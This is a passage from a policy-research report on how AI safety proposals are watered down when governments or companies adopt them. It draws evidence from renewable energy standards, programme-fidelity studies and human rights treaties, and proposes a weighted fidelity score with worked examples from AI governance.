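| Share of sales covered | 50% | 100% |
| Existing generation that counts, as a share of sales | 8% | 0% |
| Incremental requirement | 2% | 8% |

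The law with the 20 per cent target requires a quarter as much new renewable power as the law with the 8 per cent target. If existing generation were 12 per cent of sales instead of 8, it would exceed what the first law requires, and companies could comply without building anything.

In *Do state renewable portfolio standards promote in-state renewable generation* (2010), Yin and Powers tracked states over time and found that the standards had significantly increased renewable energy development in the states that passed them. They could not detect this effect when they ignored differences in how the standards were designed. Free trade in renewable energy credits could also weaken a law considerably, because companies can buy credits from elsewhere instead of building renewable generation in the state.

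Anyone who judged the policy by the yes-or-no measure would have concluded that it didn't work, because that measure counted the weak versions together with the strong ones, which did have an effect. Researchers could miss the effect of an idea in AI policy in the same way if they count laws that adopt only its name.

Later work supports the approach, with one exception. Carley and Miller (2012) devised similar measures for three kinds of state energy policy, ranging from voluntary participation to strictly enforced mandates. *Evaluating Renewable Portfolio Standards for In-State Renewable Deployment*, by Shrimali, Chan and colleagues, found that each additional percentage point of stringency was associated with a share of renewable capacity 0.28 to 0.29 points higher, controlling for design features. A more recent team added interim targets to the measure, as described in Georgia Tech's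 *Renewable Energy Policies Provide Benefits Across State Lines*.

The exception is Dong's 2018 master's thesis, *State and Federal Policy Effects on Utility-Level Renewable Energy Adoption*. Dong modified the models of Yin and Powers and of Shrimali and colleagues, adjusted the data, and found no effect from the standards, though the federal stimulus act of 2009 did increase renewable capacity. One thesis doesn't overturn the earlier results, but it suggests they depend on modelling choices as well as on a better measure of the law.

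Stringency is the best text-based measure for catching adoption in name only. The copying state's law requires nothing new and scores zero, while the rewording state's law scores as highly as the original proposal would have. But stringency measures how far a law's requirements go beyond existing practice, so a faithful law can also score zero. The rewording state's law would do so if every developer there already sent the regulator a safety case. Similarly, California's requirement to publish a safety framework adds little for companies that had already published one voluntarily, and more for a large developer that had not.

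The measure also needs a common unit, and AI safety, unlike electricity, does not have one. A researcher could count the developers a law covers or the evaluations it adds, but neither count would measure how much safer the models are.

### Checking what people do

Researchers cannot detect decoupling by examining the law alone, because people may ignore even a perfect text in practice. Health researchers study how staff deliver a programme. In one study described by Carroll and colleagues, trained coders watched videotapes of a course for parents in stepfamilies and scored how closely the educators kept to its content. Other studies examined two programmes that had been adopted on paper. A violence prevention programme reached high fidelity in a little over half of cases, and a residential programme for adolescents with drug problems spent only about half the required time on the prescribed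 activities.

Fidelity affected results in several of the studies. The course for parents improved parenting significantly when educators delivered it faithfully and much less when they didn't. Two programmes to help people with mental health problems find work had their weakest results where staff implemented them poorly.

A fidelity score shows how far practice departed from the plan, but not what changed or why. Stirman, Baumann and Miller (2019), in *The FRAME*, developed a scheme for recording each change separately. Its users note:

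- when and how the change happened;
- whether somebody planned it or made it in response to an obstacle;
- who decided on it;
- what changed;
- at what level, such as one patient, a group or a whole organisation;
- the type of change, such as removing or shortening something;
- whether it preserved the core elements;
- the goal and the circumstances behind it.

The entry for core elements can be "fidelity-consistent", "fidelity-inconsistent" or "unknown". Stirman and colleagues added "unknown" because sometimes neither theory nor evidence shows whether an element is core. The reasons for a change matter because one made to cut costs may have very different effects from one that makes a programme fit its users better. For the copying state, the scheme would record that the legislature planned a change to the duty itself, and would mark it "fidelity-inconsistent". The proposal's drafters could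 see from this record which word to argue about, which a single score would not show.

*A modified theoretical framework to assess implementation fidelity* applies such a method to a strategy that researchers in Havana developed for involving residents in controlling the mosquitoes that spread dengue. The strategy had four components, divided into 18 parts. Between 2004 and 2007, it went into use in 16 neighbourhoods of about 1,000 people each.

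Three of the developers read minutes and forms from each neighbourhood, then discussed their assessments with three other developers. They classified a part as implemented or not implemented only if all six agreed, and as modified if any of them thought it had been changed. They also recorded activities that residents had added, and refined the results in a workshop with the people who had carried out the strategy. The table adds up the results for each part across the neighbourhoods.

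| Component | Implemented as intended | Modified | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (4 parts) | 35 | 11 | 18 |
| Organisation and management (4 parts) | 17 | 12 | 35 |
| Community work (7 parts) | 45 | 12 | 55 |
| Surveillance (3 parts) | 35 | 0 | 13 |
| All 18 parts | 132 | 35 | 121 |

The 16 neighbourhoods carried out 46 per cent of the strategy as intended, changed 12 per cent and left out 42 per cent. All of them looked for environmental risks, such as places where mosquitoes breed, but only two monitored and evaluated their own work, and only three obtained outside resources. The more a part of the strategy differed from routine mosquito control, the less often they implemented it.

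Yet this variation did not cause a substantial loss of effectiveness. Perhaps the parts that most neighbourhoods left out were not core, or perhaps the surveillance that most of them kept produced much of the effect. The researchers acknowledged that their method could not settle this, because it did not show which changes had helped or harmed. They had also scored each part 0 if it was not implemented, 1 if it was modified and 2 if it was implemented faithfully. A neighbourhood that modified all 18 parts would therefore get 18 points, the same as one that implemented nine faithfully and ignored the rest.

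Researchers studying a training programme in one city proposed judging each change to a component by the principle that was supposed to make that component work. The training was meant to shift power towards residents through group learning. In one part of the city, facilitators replaced reading sessions with interactive lectures, which was compatible with that aim. They also dropped a topic on diagnosis, group work and participation because they considered it irrelevant. This conflicted with the aim because it removed the subject closest to the training's purpose, a loss that would look small if measured only as one topic out of four.

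This kind of study would expose both the copying state, which receives no safety cases, and a state with a perfect law that nobody enforces. It is also the hardest to carry out on AI companies. Observation is the most trusted method, but it takes time and requires access. Self-reports are easier to collect, but Stirman and colleagues warn that people over-report some changes, under-report others and may not notice the changes they make. The Cuban investigators could read the neighbourhoods' own forms and minutes, whereas most equivalent documents at an AI company are confidential.

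### Why ideas change

One explanation for why policies change as they spread is that adopting a policy and deciding what it contains appear to be separate decisions with different causes. Carley, Nicholson-Crotty and Miller reached that conclusion in a 2016 study, cited by Hansen and colleagues, of how states adopt, reinvent and amend renewable portfolio standards. Lawmakers first decide that they want a general kind of policy and then decide on its details. Party politics, administrative institutions and economic considerations within the state all influence the second decision. A campaign can therefore persuade lawmakers to adopt a policy that leaves out most of what the campaign proposed.

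Hays attributed the differences among the three policies to controversy. Few politicians openly oppose reporting child abuse, while public funding of election campaigns directly affects the legislators who vote on it. When a policy has determined opponents, its sponsors may have to give up provisions to win votes. According to Hansen and colleagues, Hays also found that states with a greater social need for a policy tended to adopt less comprehensive versions than the states that pioneered it. Counting adoptions among the states with the greatest need would therefore overstate how comprehensive their policies were.

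Organised interests can make adopted texts more alike. Hansen and colleagues found that states were more likely to adopt a policy if an interest group had circulated a model bill, and that the resulting laws scored about nine points higher on similarity. These laws were faithful to the interest group's version of the policy. Researchers who want governments to adopt their proposals intact could also draft legislation, since a busy legislator can copy a finished clause more easily than a journal article. But opponents can influence the text too, and in the negotiation of the EU Code of Practice, AI developers pushed it away from what its drafters had first proposed.

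The most detailed evidence concerns **the capacity of the adopter**. Hansen and colleagues tested whether "professional" legislatures, with longer sessions, more staff and better pay, copy less. Only states that passed a law have a text to compare, so the researchers used a two-stage statistical model, which estimated first whether a state adopted a policy and then how much text it borrowed. The predicted similarity score for the most professional legislature, California's, was 20.7 points lower than for the least professional, New Hampshire's, on one index and about 14 points lower on another.

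Staff spending seemed to matter most. With session length and pay held constant, an extra $100,000 of staff spending per legislator was associated with a score 3.9 points lower. This result was not statistically significant in a version of the model with weaker assumptions, so Hansen and colleagues call it suggestive. They also found that laws became more alike as time passed and more states adopted the policy. The 12 policies are not a random sample of state laws, though they vary in subject, ideology and speed of spread.

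The Cuban study seems to contradict this, since low capacity reduced fidelity there. The neighbourhoods struggled with training, time, motivation and support from local government, and many left out the parts that were new to them. The two findings are compatible because copying a text takes much less work than carrying it out. An understaffed government might therefore adopt a proposal word for word but implement little of it, so its text would closely match the original even though its practice did not. None of these studies measured both text similarity and implementation in the same place, so this remains a conjecture, but it is a good reason to be suspicious of a near-perfect copy from a government with few staff.

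New York's case suggests that capacity alone doesn't predict whether a legislature will copy. Its legislature has no limit on session length and met for 458 days in 2009 and 2010, so by Hansen and colleagues' account it should be among the least likely to copy. It wrote its own test for frontier models in 2025, but a few months later replaced that text with one modelled on California's.

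## Whether adoption in name only helps or harms

When a legislature adopts an idea's label without its substance, the people who proposed the idea have to decide whether to welcome the law or oppose it. A hollow law is worse than a faithful one, but it should be compared with no law at all, which is often the realistic alternative. There are serious arguments on both sides, and the best evidence comes from outside AI policy, from human rights treaties that governments ratified without meaning to comply.

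### How a promise can trap its maker

Suppose a government announces a policy it does not intend to carry out. Critics can still use the announcement against it if four things are true:

1. The government has publicly endorsed a standard, sincerely or not.
2. The standard is clear enough for outsiders to recognise a breach.
3. Somebody whom others take seriously points out the breach.
4. The government cares about its reputation with the people who hear the complaint.

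A government that adopts a label in name only still has a reason to do some of what it promised, because it would otherwise look hypocritical. Schimmelfennig, in *The Community Trap* (2001), calls this "rhetorical entrapment" and uses it to explain why the European Union agreed to admit formerly communist countries.

In the early 1990s only three of the 12 member states, Britain, Denmark and Germany, wanted an early and firm commitment to enlargement. Poorer members such as Spain and Portugal expected to lose subsidies and markets. The applicants couldn't win membership by bargaining, since most of them did 40 to 65 per cent of their trade with the EU, while their region accounted for at most 5 per cent of an average member's external trade.

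The members of the European Community had long described it as open to all of Europe's democracies, and the applicants and their allies kept quoting this back to them. Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, mocked politicians who made "fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and opposed trade concessions on Monday. In 1991 France felt obliged to endorse the membership hopes of Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland in treaties with each of them, and Hungary's prime minister said publicly that he trusted the French president's word. Each small promise made it more embarrassing to refuse the applicants. The governments accepted enlargement as an objective in 1993 and opened the accession process in 1998 with ten countries, all of which had joined by 2007.

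In Schimmelfennig's account, shame stopped the reluctant governments from openly opposing enlargement, but he doesn't claim that it changed anyone's preferences. Instead, the governments defended their interests in the accompanying negotiations, where even minor trade concessions were hard to get. Shame may therefore be less useful to critics who want to add substance to a law adopted in name only, because the missing provisions are usually the expensive details rather than the general promise.

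The political theorist Jon Elster calls a related effect "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". People who argue in public have to present their interests as impartial principles and then apply those principles consistently. In 1997 Denmark, Italy and Sweden were unhappy with a list of candidates for EU membership that favoured central Europe over their own neighbours. They argued that the EU must not create a new division of Europe, without mentioning their neighbours. That argument covered all ten applicants, and the EU formally opened the process to all of them, though it began detailed talks with only five. Italy had been one of the governments trying to delay enlargement.

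The second of the four premises is the weakest for adoption in name only. The EU's standard was fairly precise. Its founding treaty let any European state apply, and later texts required democracy, the rule of law, human rights and a market economy. Schimmelfennig lists three ways to escape such an argument: disputing the norm, attacking the critic's credibility, and denying that the norm applies to the case. The last is easy when the standard is vague. If a restaurant has a "smoke-free" sign but no rule behind it, and a customer complains about the smoking tables at the back, the owner may reply that the sign only ever meant the front room. The customer can quote the campaigners' definition, but the owner never agreed to it.

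Supporters also hope that somebody will fill an empty clause later. This assumes that amending a law is easier than passing one, and that people still want the substance once the label is in place. The EU case gives this hope some support. Without authority from the member states, the Commission wrote in its draft agreements with applicant countries that the agreements would help them towards membership. No government formally objected, and the Commission later wrote about accession as if everyone had already agreed to it. American states have also amended their renewable energy standards after adopting them. But these examples are a biased sample, because people write histories of the clauses that became important. A fair test would start from a list of all the empty clauses of some period, including the forgotten ones.

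### False assurance, used-up demand and blurred words

One of three arguments that adoption in name only does harm is that it gives false assurance. People see the label, infer that the substance is there, and stop checking, as the RAF did with the hollow safety case of the Nimrod aircraft. The doubtful step is the inference, since people may know that a label is empty.

Nielsen and Simmons's *Rewards for Ratification* found almost no evidence that other countries reward governments for ratifying human rights treaties, which many scholars had assumed was why governments ratify. They checked whether ratifying four agreements on torture and on civil and political rights led to more foreign aid, more trade and investment agreements, or more public praise. They argue that donors have better information to go on than a signature. When the US Congress barred economic aid to severe violators in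 1975, it commissioned a report on each country's practices instead of relying on which treaties the country had joined.

This result weakens the argument from false assurance but does not refute it, because a government that earns no praise for ratifying can still face fewer awkward questions afterwards. The result also comes from a field where several organisations publish yearly reports on what governments do. A label is more likely to mislead where nobody publishes such reports.

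The next argument is that a hollow measure reduces the demand for a real one. American law treats a company more leniently if it has an internal compliance programme. In a 2003 article on "cosmetic compliance", the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argued that there was little evidence that such programmes deter misconduct, and that they may largely be window dressing. If so, companies spend money on programmes that do little, and the law deters misconduct less than it would without the leniency.

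The development researchers Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock describe a similar trap in poor countries. A ministry copies the outward form of a successful one, such as its organisation chart or procurement law, and donors reward the resemblance. The researchers call this isomorphic mimicry, by analogy with harmless animals that survive by looking like dangerous ones. The ministry can go for years without getting better at its work, and its staff gain little by proposing real reforms, because looking reformed already brings in money.

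Both versions of the argument assume that adopting the label brings a reward. In Krawiec's version the reward is written into law, so the assumption is solid, but Nielsen and Simmons's result is a reason to doubt it for treaties. Both versions also assume that a real measure would otherwise have been adopted. If the legislature would have done nothing, there was no demand for the hollow law to use up. This assumption is the hardest to test, because it depends on what would have happened if the hollow law had not passed.

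Adopting a label in name only can also make the term less useful to the people who coined it. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues examined whether benchmarks presented as measures of AI safety measured anything separate from general capability. Many scores rose with models' general capabilities, so a developer could present ordinary progress as progress in safety. The result applies to the benchmarks and models of that time, but critics have since made similar complaints about AI safety cases.

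Proponents who lose a word can choose another, so this harm is rarely permanent. But a new word takes years to catch on, and existing laws and promises don't contain it. Blurring also undermines entrapment, which depends on a clear standard. Once "safety case" can mean four different documents, nobody can show that a company with one of the four has broken its promise. Critics who want to hold an adopter to a label therefore need to do it early, while people still agree on what it means.

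### Treaties that governments did not mean to keep

By 2001 each of the six core UN human rights treaties had between 124 and 191 member states. Each treaty has a committee that gathers information on members' conduct but cannot enforce anything. Guatemala had ratified all six by 1992, and its human rights violations reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

Ratifying a treaty and then ignoring it is only partly like adoption in name only. The government has accepted the full text but does not follow it, which is decoupling, so critics have a detailed standard to quote. If entrapment often fails even then, it should fail more often where a law has only the label.

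Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, studied 166 countries over nearly 40 years in five areas: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records than those that had not, but whatever makes a government respect rights may also make it ratify. Hathaway therefore controlled for a country's wealth, level of democracy, wars, population and previous year's record, among other things, and tested whether countries that had ratified did better or worse than expected from these factors.

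Of Hathaway's ten analyses of the worldwide treaties, eight found no statistically significant difference between countries that ratified and countries that didn't. The other two found worse records among ratifiers, one on genocide and one on torture. Neither result was robust, because both depended on whether she controlled for lasting differences between countries. The genocide result appeared only with that control and the torture result only without it. Results for full democracies were somewhat better. In eight further analyses, those that ratified had better records than expected in three and worse in two, both on torture.

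Hathaway attributes the bad results to the difference between expressing a position and acting on it. If nobody monitors a treaty closely, a government gets credit for joining regardless of what it does next, and joining may relieve the pressure to make difficult changes. This is the crowding-out argument applied to states. Hathaway also acknowledges that treaties might help in the long run by giving activists a public commitment to cite.

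Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, tested both halves of that idea together. They rated state repression (political imprisonment, torture, disappearances and murder) for each country and year, from 1 for systematic terror to 5 for rare abuse. They then counted how many of the six treaties a country had ratified and how many international non-governmental organisations its citizens belonged to. A negative figure in the table means more repression. The second column gives the effect of ratifying one more treaty, and the last the effect of membership in 100 more organisations.

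| Model | One more treaty | 100 more organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, 2,058 country-years | −0.069, significant | +0.03, significant |
| Adding civil war | −0.065, significant | +0.04, significant |
| Adding a marker for the years after the Cold War | −0.043, not significant at 5% | +0.04, significant |
| A separate effect for each year, without the previous year's rating | −0.034, not significant | +0.05, significant |

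Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call the effect of human rights treaties a "paradox of empty promises". The treaties did not directly improve governments' conduct and may have hidden worsening repression, but they gave activists a recognised standard with which to press governments. In the main model, membership in roughly 230 more international non-governmental organisations would offset the increase in repression associated with ratifying one more treaty. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui could not tell whether ratification encouraged repression or merely failed to stop repression that was already rising.

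Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), reached a more hopeful conclusion. Other states seldom enforce human rights treaties, so the pressure has to come from citizens, who need both a motive and some chance of success. In a stable democracy, people have little motive because most already have the rights in question. In a stable autocracy, they want those rights badly, but the state will crush a protest. Both conditions are likely to hold only in the countries between these two. Simmons found that ratification improved several measures of civil and political rights, women's rights, children's rights and freedom from torture on average, and especially in this large middle group.

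In a later article, *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2012) called the evidence "pretty compelling" and "hardly the last word". The article also reports an experiment on the fourth premise of entrapment, that a government loses something by breaking a promise. Between 2005 and 2011, Simmons asked well-informed people in the United States and Colombia whether their country should follow rules limiting psychological abuse of detainees, even if this made it harder to collect intelligence. A random half also read that the Convention against Torture, which their country had ratified, outlaws such abuse. The answers suggested that people who know about a legal commitment hold their government to it. However, answering a survey demands much less of people than protesting does, and the respondents were opinion leaders, not ordinary voters.

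### Why the studies disagree

One dispute is over which governments ratify. If a government condemned for torture ratifies a treaty to quiet its critics, the torture led to the ratification, but the treaty will look harmful in the statistics. Hathaway could not rule this out. The usual remedy is to find a variable that affects ratification and has no other link with abuse, and she had found no suitable one. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui measured their explanatory factors a year or more before the outcome and got much the same result. That puts ratification before the repression, but it doesn't account for whatever led the government to ratify.

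The other dispute concerns the ratings, which scholars derive from yearly reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017) presents evidence that monitors have changed the standard they use to judge governments, and that this change hides real improvements.

In a hypothetical country in 1985, police torture 100 people with electric shocks and beat 150, but monitors count only the electric shocks as torture. In 1995 police shock 50 people and beat 80, and monitors now count both. Abuse has nearly halved, from 250 cases to 130, but recorded torture has risen from 100 cases to 130. If the government ratified a treaty in 1990, a statistical model will associate the treaty with more torture.

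After correcting for such changes, the 2017 study found that ratification was associated with more respect for rights. The table above fits this explanation, since the harmful effect shrank and lost significance once Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui allowed for differences between years. They had checked for reporting bias by comparing reports on 15 countries before and after each joined the torture convention, and found that the reports had not become systematically longer or more detailed. But that check would miss a slow change in what monitors count as abuse. Hathaway noticed a bias in the opposite direction, because the State Department seemed to judge new ratifiers more leniently for a while.

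The evidence that empty ratification makes repression worse is therefore weak. The evidence that ratification helps by itself is better than it was in 2005, but it depends on correcting the ratings. Hathaway, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, and Simmons agree more closely that a treaty's effect depends on who can use it, but they disagree about where treaties help most. Hathaway found the best results in full democracies, though most of those results disappeared when she included less complete democracies, whereas Simmons expected little change in stable democracies.

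### When a label gains substance

The best-supported condition for adoption in name only to help is that people inside the country want what was promised and can safely demand it. Simmons's results for her middle group of countries and the consistent effect of non-governmental organisations both support this. The evidence on non-governmental organisations is less certain, because citizens who can join hundreds of international organisations probably live under a milder government to begin with.

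Courts are a plausible route for such demands. Simmons cites work by Dancy and Sikkink that associated specific treaty commitments with much more domestic human rights litigation, and earlier work by Kim and Sikkink that linked such litigation to better outcomes. Both steps have support, but two separate studies are weaker evidence for the whole path than one study that follows the same cases from commitment to outcome.

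Reporting duties alone do not seem to be enough. All six treaties have committees that collect information, yet member countries' conduct did not reliably improve. Hathaway contrasts them with an article on currency restrictions in the International Monetary Fund's agreement, which did influence governments significantly. Information on compliance with that article is readily available, and investors can punish a country that breaks it. Reports seem to matter when readers can act on them. An optional protocol to the treaty on civil and political rights lets individuals complain to a UN committee. Countries that accepted it did no better on civil liberties overall, but full democracies that accepted it did better.

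AI policy meets these conditions only in part. In Europe, groups such as CDT can quote the AI Act against the Code of Practice, and the Commission can now fine developers, but model reports are confidential, so outsiders will seldom see a breach. The American state laws give critics a published framework to cite, though each developer writes its own and can make it vague. The White House Accord has no legal penalty. One early case is evidence against entrapment. Critics quoted Anthropic's old pause commitment back at the company in 2026, but its policy still makes the promise to delay depend on competitors. Another case is weak evidence that a law's substance can be added later. Illinois adopted thresholds like California's and added an independent auditor, but the addition came from a different state, and the audits have not started. There is no evidence yet on whether hollow AI labels have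 made real safeguards more or less likely, or made legislators and voters less worried. Adapting Simmons's experiment would be a cheap way to study the second question. Researchers could tell a random half of a sample that an AI company has a safety framework, then ask everyone whether the company needs regulating.

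## How to score an uptake that changed the original idea

To judge whether a hollow law does more harm than no law, we first have to decide how much of the original idea it keeps. Universities, funders and research organisations already use scales for the influence of research on policy, but most record how far an idea travelled, and a diluted idea can travel as far as a faithful one. Scoring the idea's core components one by one works better, though the result depends heavily on which text counts as the original and how much weight each component gets.

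### Scales of research use

In 1979 Carol Weiss described seven things people mean by "using research", summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. Researchers tend to hope for the problem-solving kind, in which officials use a study to answer a question. Weiss thought this was rare because it requires a well-defined decision, clear and timely findings, and no strong opposing political interest. She thought most social research had its effect through "enlightenment", as its concepts gradually changed how people thought about an issue.

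Weiss also described political and tactical uses of research. In political use, officials who have already made up their minds may cite whatever research supports them. In tactical use, the findings hardly matter, and an agency may fund a study to deflect criticism or to borrow a well-known researcher's prestige. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) treats both as one category, also known as symbolic use.

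Symbolic use differs from adoption in name only because it describes a motive, whereas fidelity describes content. A minister who cites a paper on safety cases to defend a law she had already drafted is using the paper symbolically, even if her law contains everything the paper asks for. Another minister may sincerely admire the paper and still leave out the regulator's power to refuse. The foundation also points out that people sometimes use research unknowingly. For example, a school district may adopt a curriculum without knowing that research supports it, and would then report no use in a survey.

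In 1980, Knott and Wildavsky divided research use into seven ordered stages, which Shafer lists in *Defining Utilization*. The last column applies each stage to a paper proposing safety cases.

| Rung | What has to happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reception | The decision-maker receives the report | The paper is in a minister's inbox |
| Cognition | She reads it | She gets through it on a train |
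| Reference | It changes her perspective | She starts to doubt the existing checks |
| Effort | She uses it to persuade others | She quotes it to the cabinet |
| Adoption | A governing body adopts one or more of the recommendations | Parliament passes a law |
| Implementation | The recommendations enter an agency's operations | Inspectors start work |
| Impact | The report changes some aspect of the problem | Developers release models differently |

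The words "one or more" make the ladder unsuitable for measuring fidelity. If a legislature adopts only the least important of a paper's seven recommendations, the paper reaches the "adoption" rung, just as it would if all seven were adopted. Even the top rung requires only a change, which could be for the worse.

Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001), in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, used a six-rung version of the ladder to survey 1,229 social scientists at Canadian universities. A third reached the top rung, where practitioners apply the results, while 29 per cent had not sent their results to the people concerned. Respondents judged their own success, and passed a rung if they said it happened "sometimes" or more often. The top rung covered "applications and extension" of their results, so a practitioner who changed an idea a great deal still counted as having used it.

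British universities have more at stake when they claim influence, because the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment of their research, grades written case studies of its impact on reach and significance. The guidance for the next round, REF 2029 (2025), defines impact as an effect on, change or benefit to the economy, society, public policy or other areas outside academia. The research must have made a "distinct and material contribution", meaning that without it the impact would have been significantly smaller or would not have happened. The guidance sets this demanding test of cause but does not require the policy to resemble the research. A case study of a national law that left out half of what the researchers proposed could still score well on reach.

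Researchers can instead count citations in databases of policy documents. The largest, Overton, held about 17.5 million documents in June 2025. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* that only 7.7 per cent of them contained a reference that Overton could match to scholarly work. *Science cited in policy documents* (2024) found that policy documents had cited 3.9 per cent of more than 18 million publications, so citation counts cannot measure the influence of most of those publications.

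Overton calls policy citations "one narrow measure of evidence use" and notes that policy documents may cite a news story about a study rather than the study. The United Nations University searches Overton in five ways, because a document may name one of its institutes without citing any of its papers. These searches find more documents, but someone still has to read them to learn whether a government did what the research proposed.

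In *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents*, Mokarrama and Alhoori (2025) used language models to compare the meaning of about 2,000 studies of young people with that of the American policy documents that cited them. They concluded that the cited research was mostly relevant. But a measure of relevance would barely distinguish a law that requires safety cases from one that merely permits them, because both are about the same subject.

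### One organisation's claim

The Gradient Institute's *Impact Report 2025* displays a large "80%" under the heading of policy influence, for the share of the Australian Government's AI guides for industry that Gradient shaped. A figure of 80% requires at least five guides, and if there were exactly five, shaping one more or one fewer would change it by 20 points. "Shaped" could mean anything from writing a guide to commenting on a draft.

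At least part of the claim has a clear basis. In July 2025 the government's National AI Centre engaged the Gradient Institute to co-develop practical guidance on using AI safely, and together they produced six essential practices. Gradient therefore deserves some credit for the guidance.

Fidelity is harder to establish, because an organisation that drafts guidance jointly with a government may have no earlier proposal to compare the result with. An evaluator would need to know what Gradient wanted before the work began and what it gave up. The figure is good evidence of Gradient's involvement but of little else, and it doesn't show whether businesses follow the guides.

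### A procedure in five steps

1. **Fix the original.** Name the text that makes the proposal, with its version and date. If the proposal is spread over several texts, name them all. Each must predate the adoption.
2. **List and weight the core components before reading the adopted text.** Divide 100 points among them according to how much the intended effect depends on each, on the authors' own account. Losing any core component costs some of that effect. If losing one would leave none of it, mark that component as essential.
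3. **Code each component.** Give 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is weaker, and 1 if it is as proposed. A stronger version also gets 1, with a plus sign beside it. If the text does not settle the matter, write "undetermined" and calculate the score both ways.
4. **Record scope and force separately.** Note which people and systems the policy covers, whom it binds and with what penalty.
5. **Use two coders who work apart.** Report how often they agreed and where they did not.

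The order matters most in the second step, because a coder who has already read the law can easily decide that whatever it left out was never very important.

The score leaves out scope and force because a single number would hide them. The copying state's law, which changed only "shall" to "may", would score 100 although it binds nobody. If force were one more item in the average, this law would lose only a few points when it should lose nearly all 100. But when a particular power is central to the original, like the North Sea regulator's power to refuse a safety case, it also belongs on the list of components.

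Raw agreement between coders can flatter them when one code is very common. Suppose each coder marks 80 per cent of components "as proposed" and the rest "weaker". They would agree on 68 per cent of components by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 86 per cent, the usual correction, Cohen's kappa, gives:

(0.86 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With only five or six components in a case, one changed code can change kappa a lot, so it is better to calculate it over all the cases in a study.

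### Two formulas

The simplest fidelity score is a weighted average:

F = Σ wᵢsᵢ

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of component *i*, *sᵢ* is its code between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 100. The stricter version multiplies this by a switch for each essential component:

E = F × g₁ × g₂ × …

Each *g* is 0 if that essential component is absent and 1 if it is present in any form.

The hypothetical law on pre-release testing shows how F and E can differ. Researchers wanted an outside body to do the testing, but the law let developers do it. Testing is worth 30 points, the outside body 50 and the timing 20, and the outside body is marked as essential. The law kept the testing and the timing, so F is 30 + 0 + 20 = 50, but E is 0 because the law dropped the outside body.

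The average is misleading here because the law gets half marks despite omitting the proposal's essential component. The problem gets worse as the coder lists more components. With ten equally weighted components, a law that omitted only the essential one would score 90.

The strict version misleads in other ways. It gives this law the same score as no law at all, although tests that the developers run and publish are worth something. The score can also depend on a single judgement. If the law lets a developer choose and pay its own consultant, a coder who calls that a "weaker" outside body gives the law 75, and a coder who calls it "absent" gives it 0. That gap makes it very tempting to argue about which components are essential.

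Reporting both figures is the best course. A wide gap between them tells the reader that something essential has gone.

### Three worked scores

The weights below are illustrative, and a real study would need to justify them. The codes reflect the facts of each case as far as they are known.

The table scores a safety-case requirement, the "affirmative case" Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy, against both the research proposal by Buhl and colleagues and the North Sea regime.

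| Component | Weight, research proposal | Code | Weight, North Sea | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-level claim | 15 | As proposed | 10 | As proposed |
| Explicit argument | 25, essential | As proposed | 15 | As proposed |
| Evidence | 20 | As proposed | 15 | As proposed |
| Search for counter-evidence | 10 | Undetermined | 10 | Undetermined |
| Review | 20 | As proposed | 15 | Weaker |
| Power to refuse | 0 | Not scored | 25, essential | Absent |
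| Upkeep | 10 | Undetermined | 10 | Undetermined |
| **F** | | **80 to 100** | | **47.5 to 67.5** |
| **E** | | **80 to 100** | | **0** |

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust review the case. Buhl and colleagues allow an internal reviewer, but a North Sea regulator would not accept internal review as a substitute for its own. Two components remain undetermined until the coders check the rest of the policy for them. The scope is narrow because the promise covers only risks from models with misaligned goals, and the promise is voluntary.

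In the UK renaming, the original is the remit of the AI Safety Institute as government texts of 2023 and 2024 described it, and the adopted version is the work of the AI Security Institute. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists its test areas as cyber security, biology and chemistry assistance, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. The three sets of weights might come from a neutral coder, a researcher who studies catastrophic risks, and a civil rights lawyer.

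| Component | Code | Equal weights | Catastrophe first | Discrimination first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | As proposed | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Cyberattacks | As proposed | 20 | 25 | 10 |
| Loss of control | Stronger | 20 | 35 | 10 |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Coders disagree | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Bias and discrimination | Absent | 20 | 0 | 50, essential |
| **F** | | **70 to 80** | **95 to 100** | **40 to 50** |
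| **E** | | **70 to 80** | **95 to 100** | **0** |

The coders could reasonably disagree about persuasion. One might take "human influence" to mean that the work continues unchanged. The other might answer that the 2024 list also included psychological impacts and influence on democracy, and that two words in a factsheet don't show whether anyone still studies those topics. The coders agree on the other four codes, and this one changes the score by at most ten points. The force is unchanged, because the institute had no legal power over developers under either name.

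The table scores the EU Code's rule on outside evaluators, with its two exemptions, against the 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues and against the Code's first draft.

| Original | Component | Weight | Code | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White paper, 2023 | Outside experts examine the model | 50 | Weaker | 25 |
| | Results of the risk assessment determine the release | 50 | Weaker | 25 |
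| | **F** | | | **50** |
| First draft of the Code, 2024 | No stated exemptions | 25 | Weaker | 12.5 |
| | Evaluators are independent experts | 25 | As proposed | 25 |
| | Testing happens before release | 25 | As proposed | 25 |
| | Evaluators get the access they need | 25 | Stronger | 25 |
| | **F** | | | **87.5** |

The access rule shows why "stronger" should not earn extra points. If it scored 1.5 instead of 1, the total against the first draft would be 100, and the score would no longer reflect the exemptions. Better access to some models does not make up for exempting others from evaluation.

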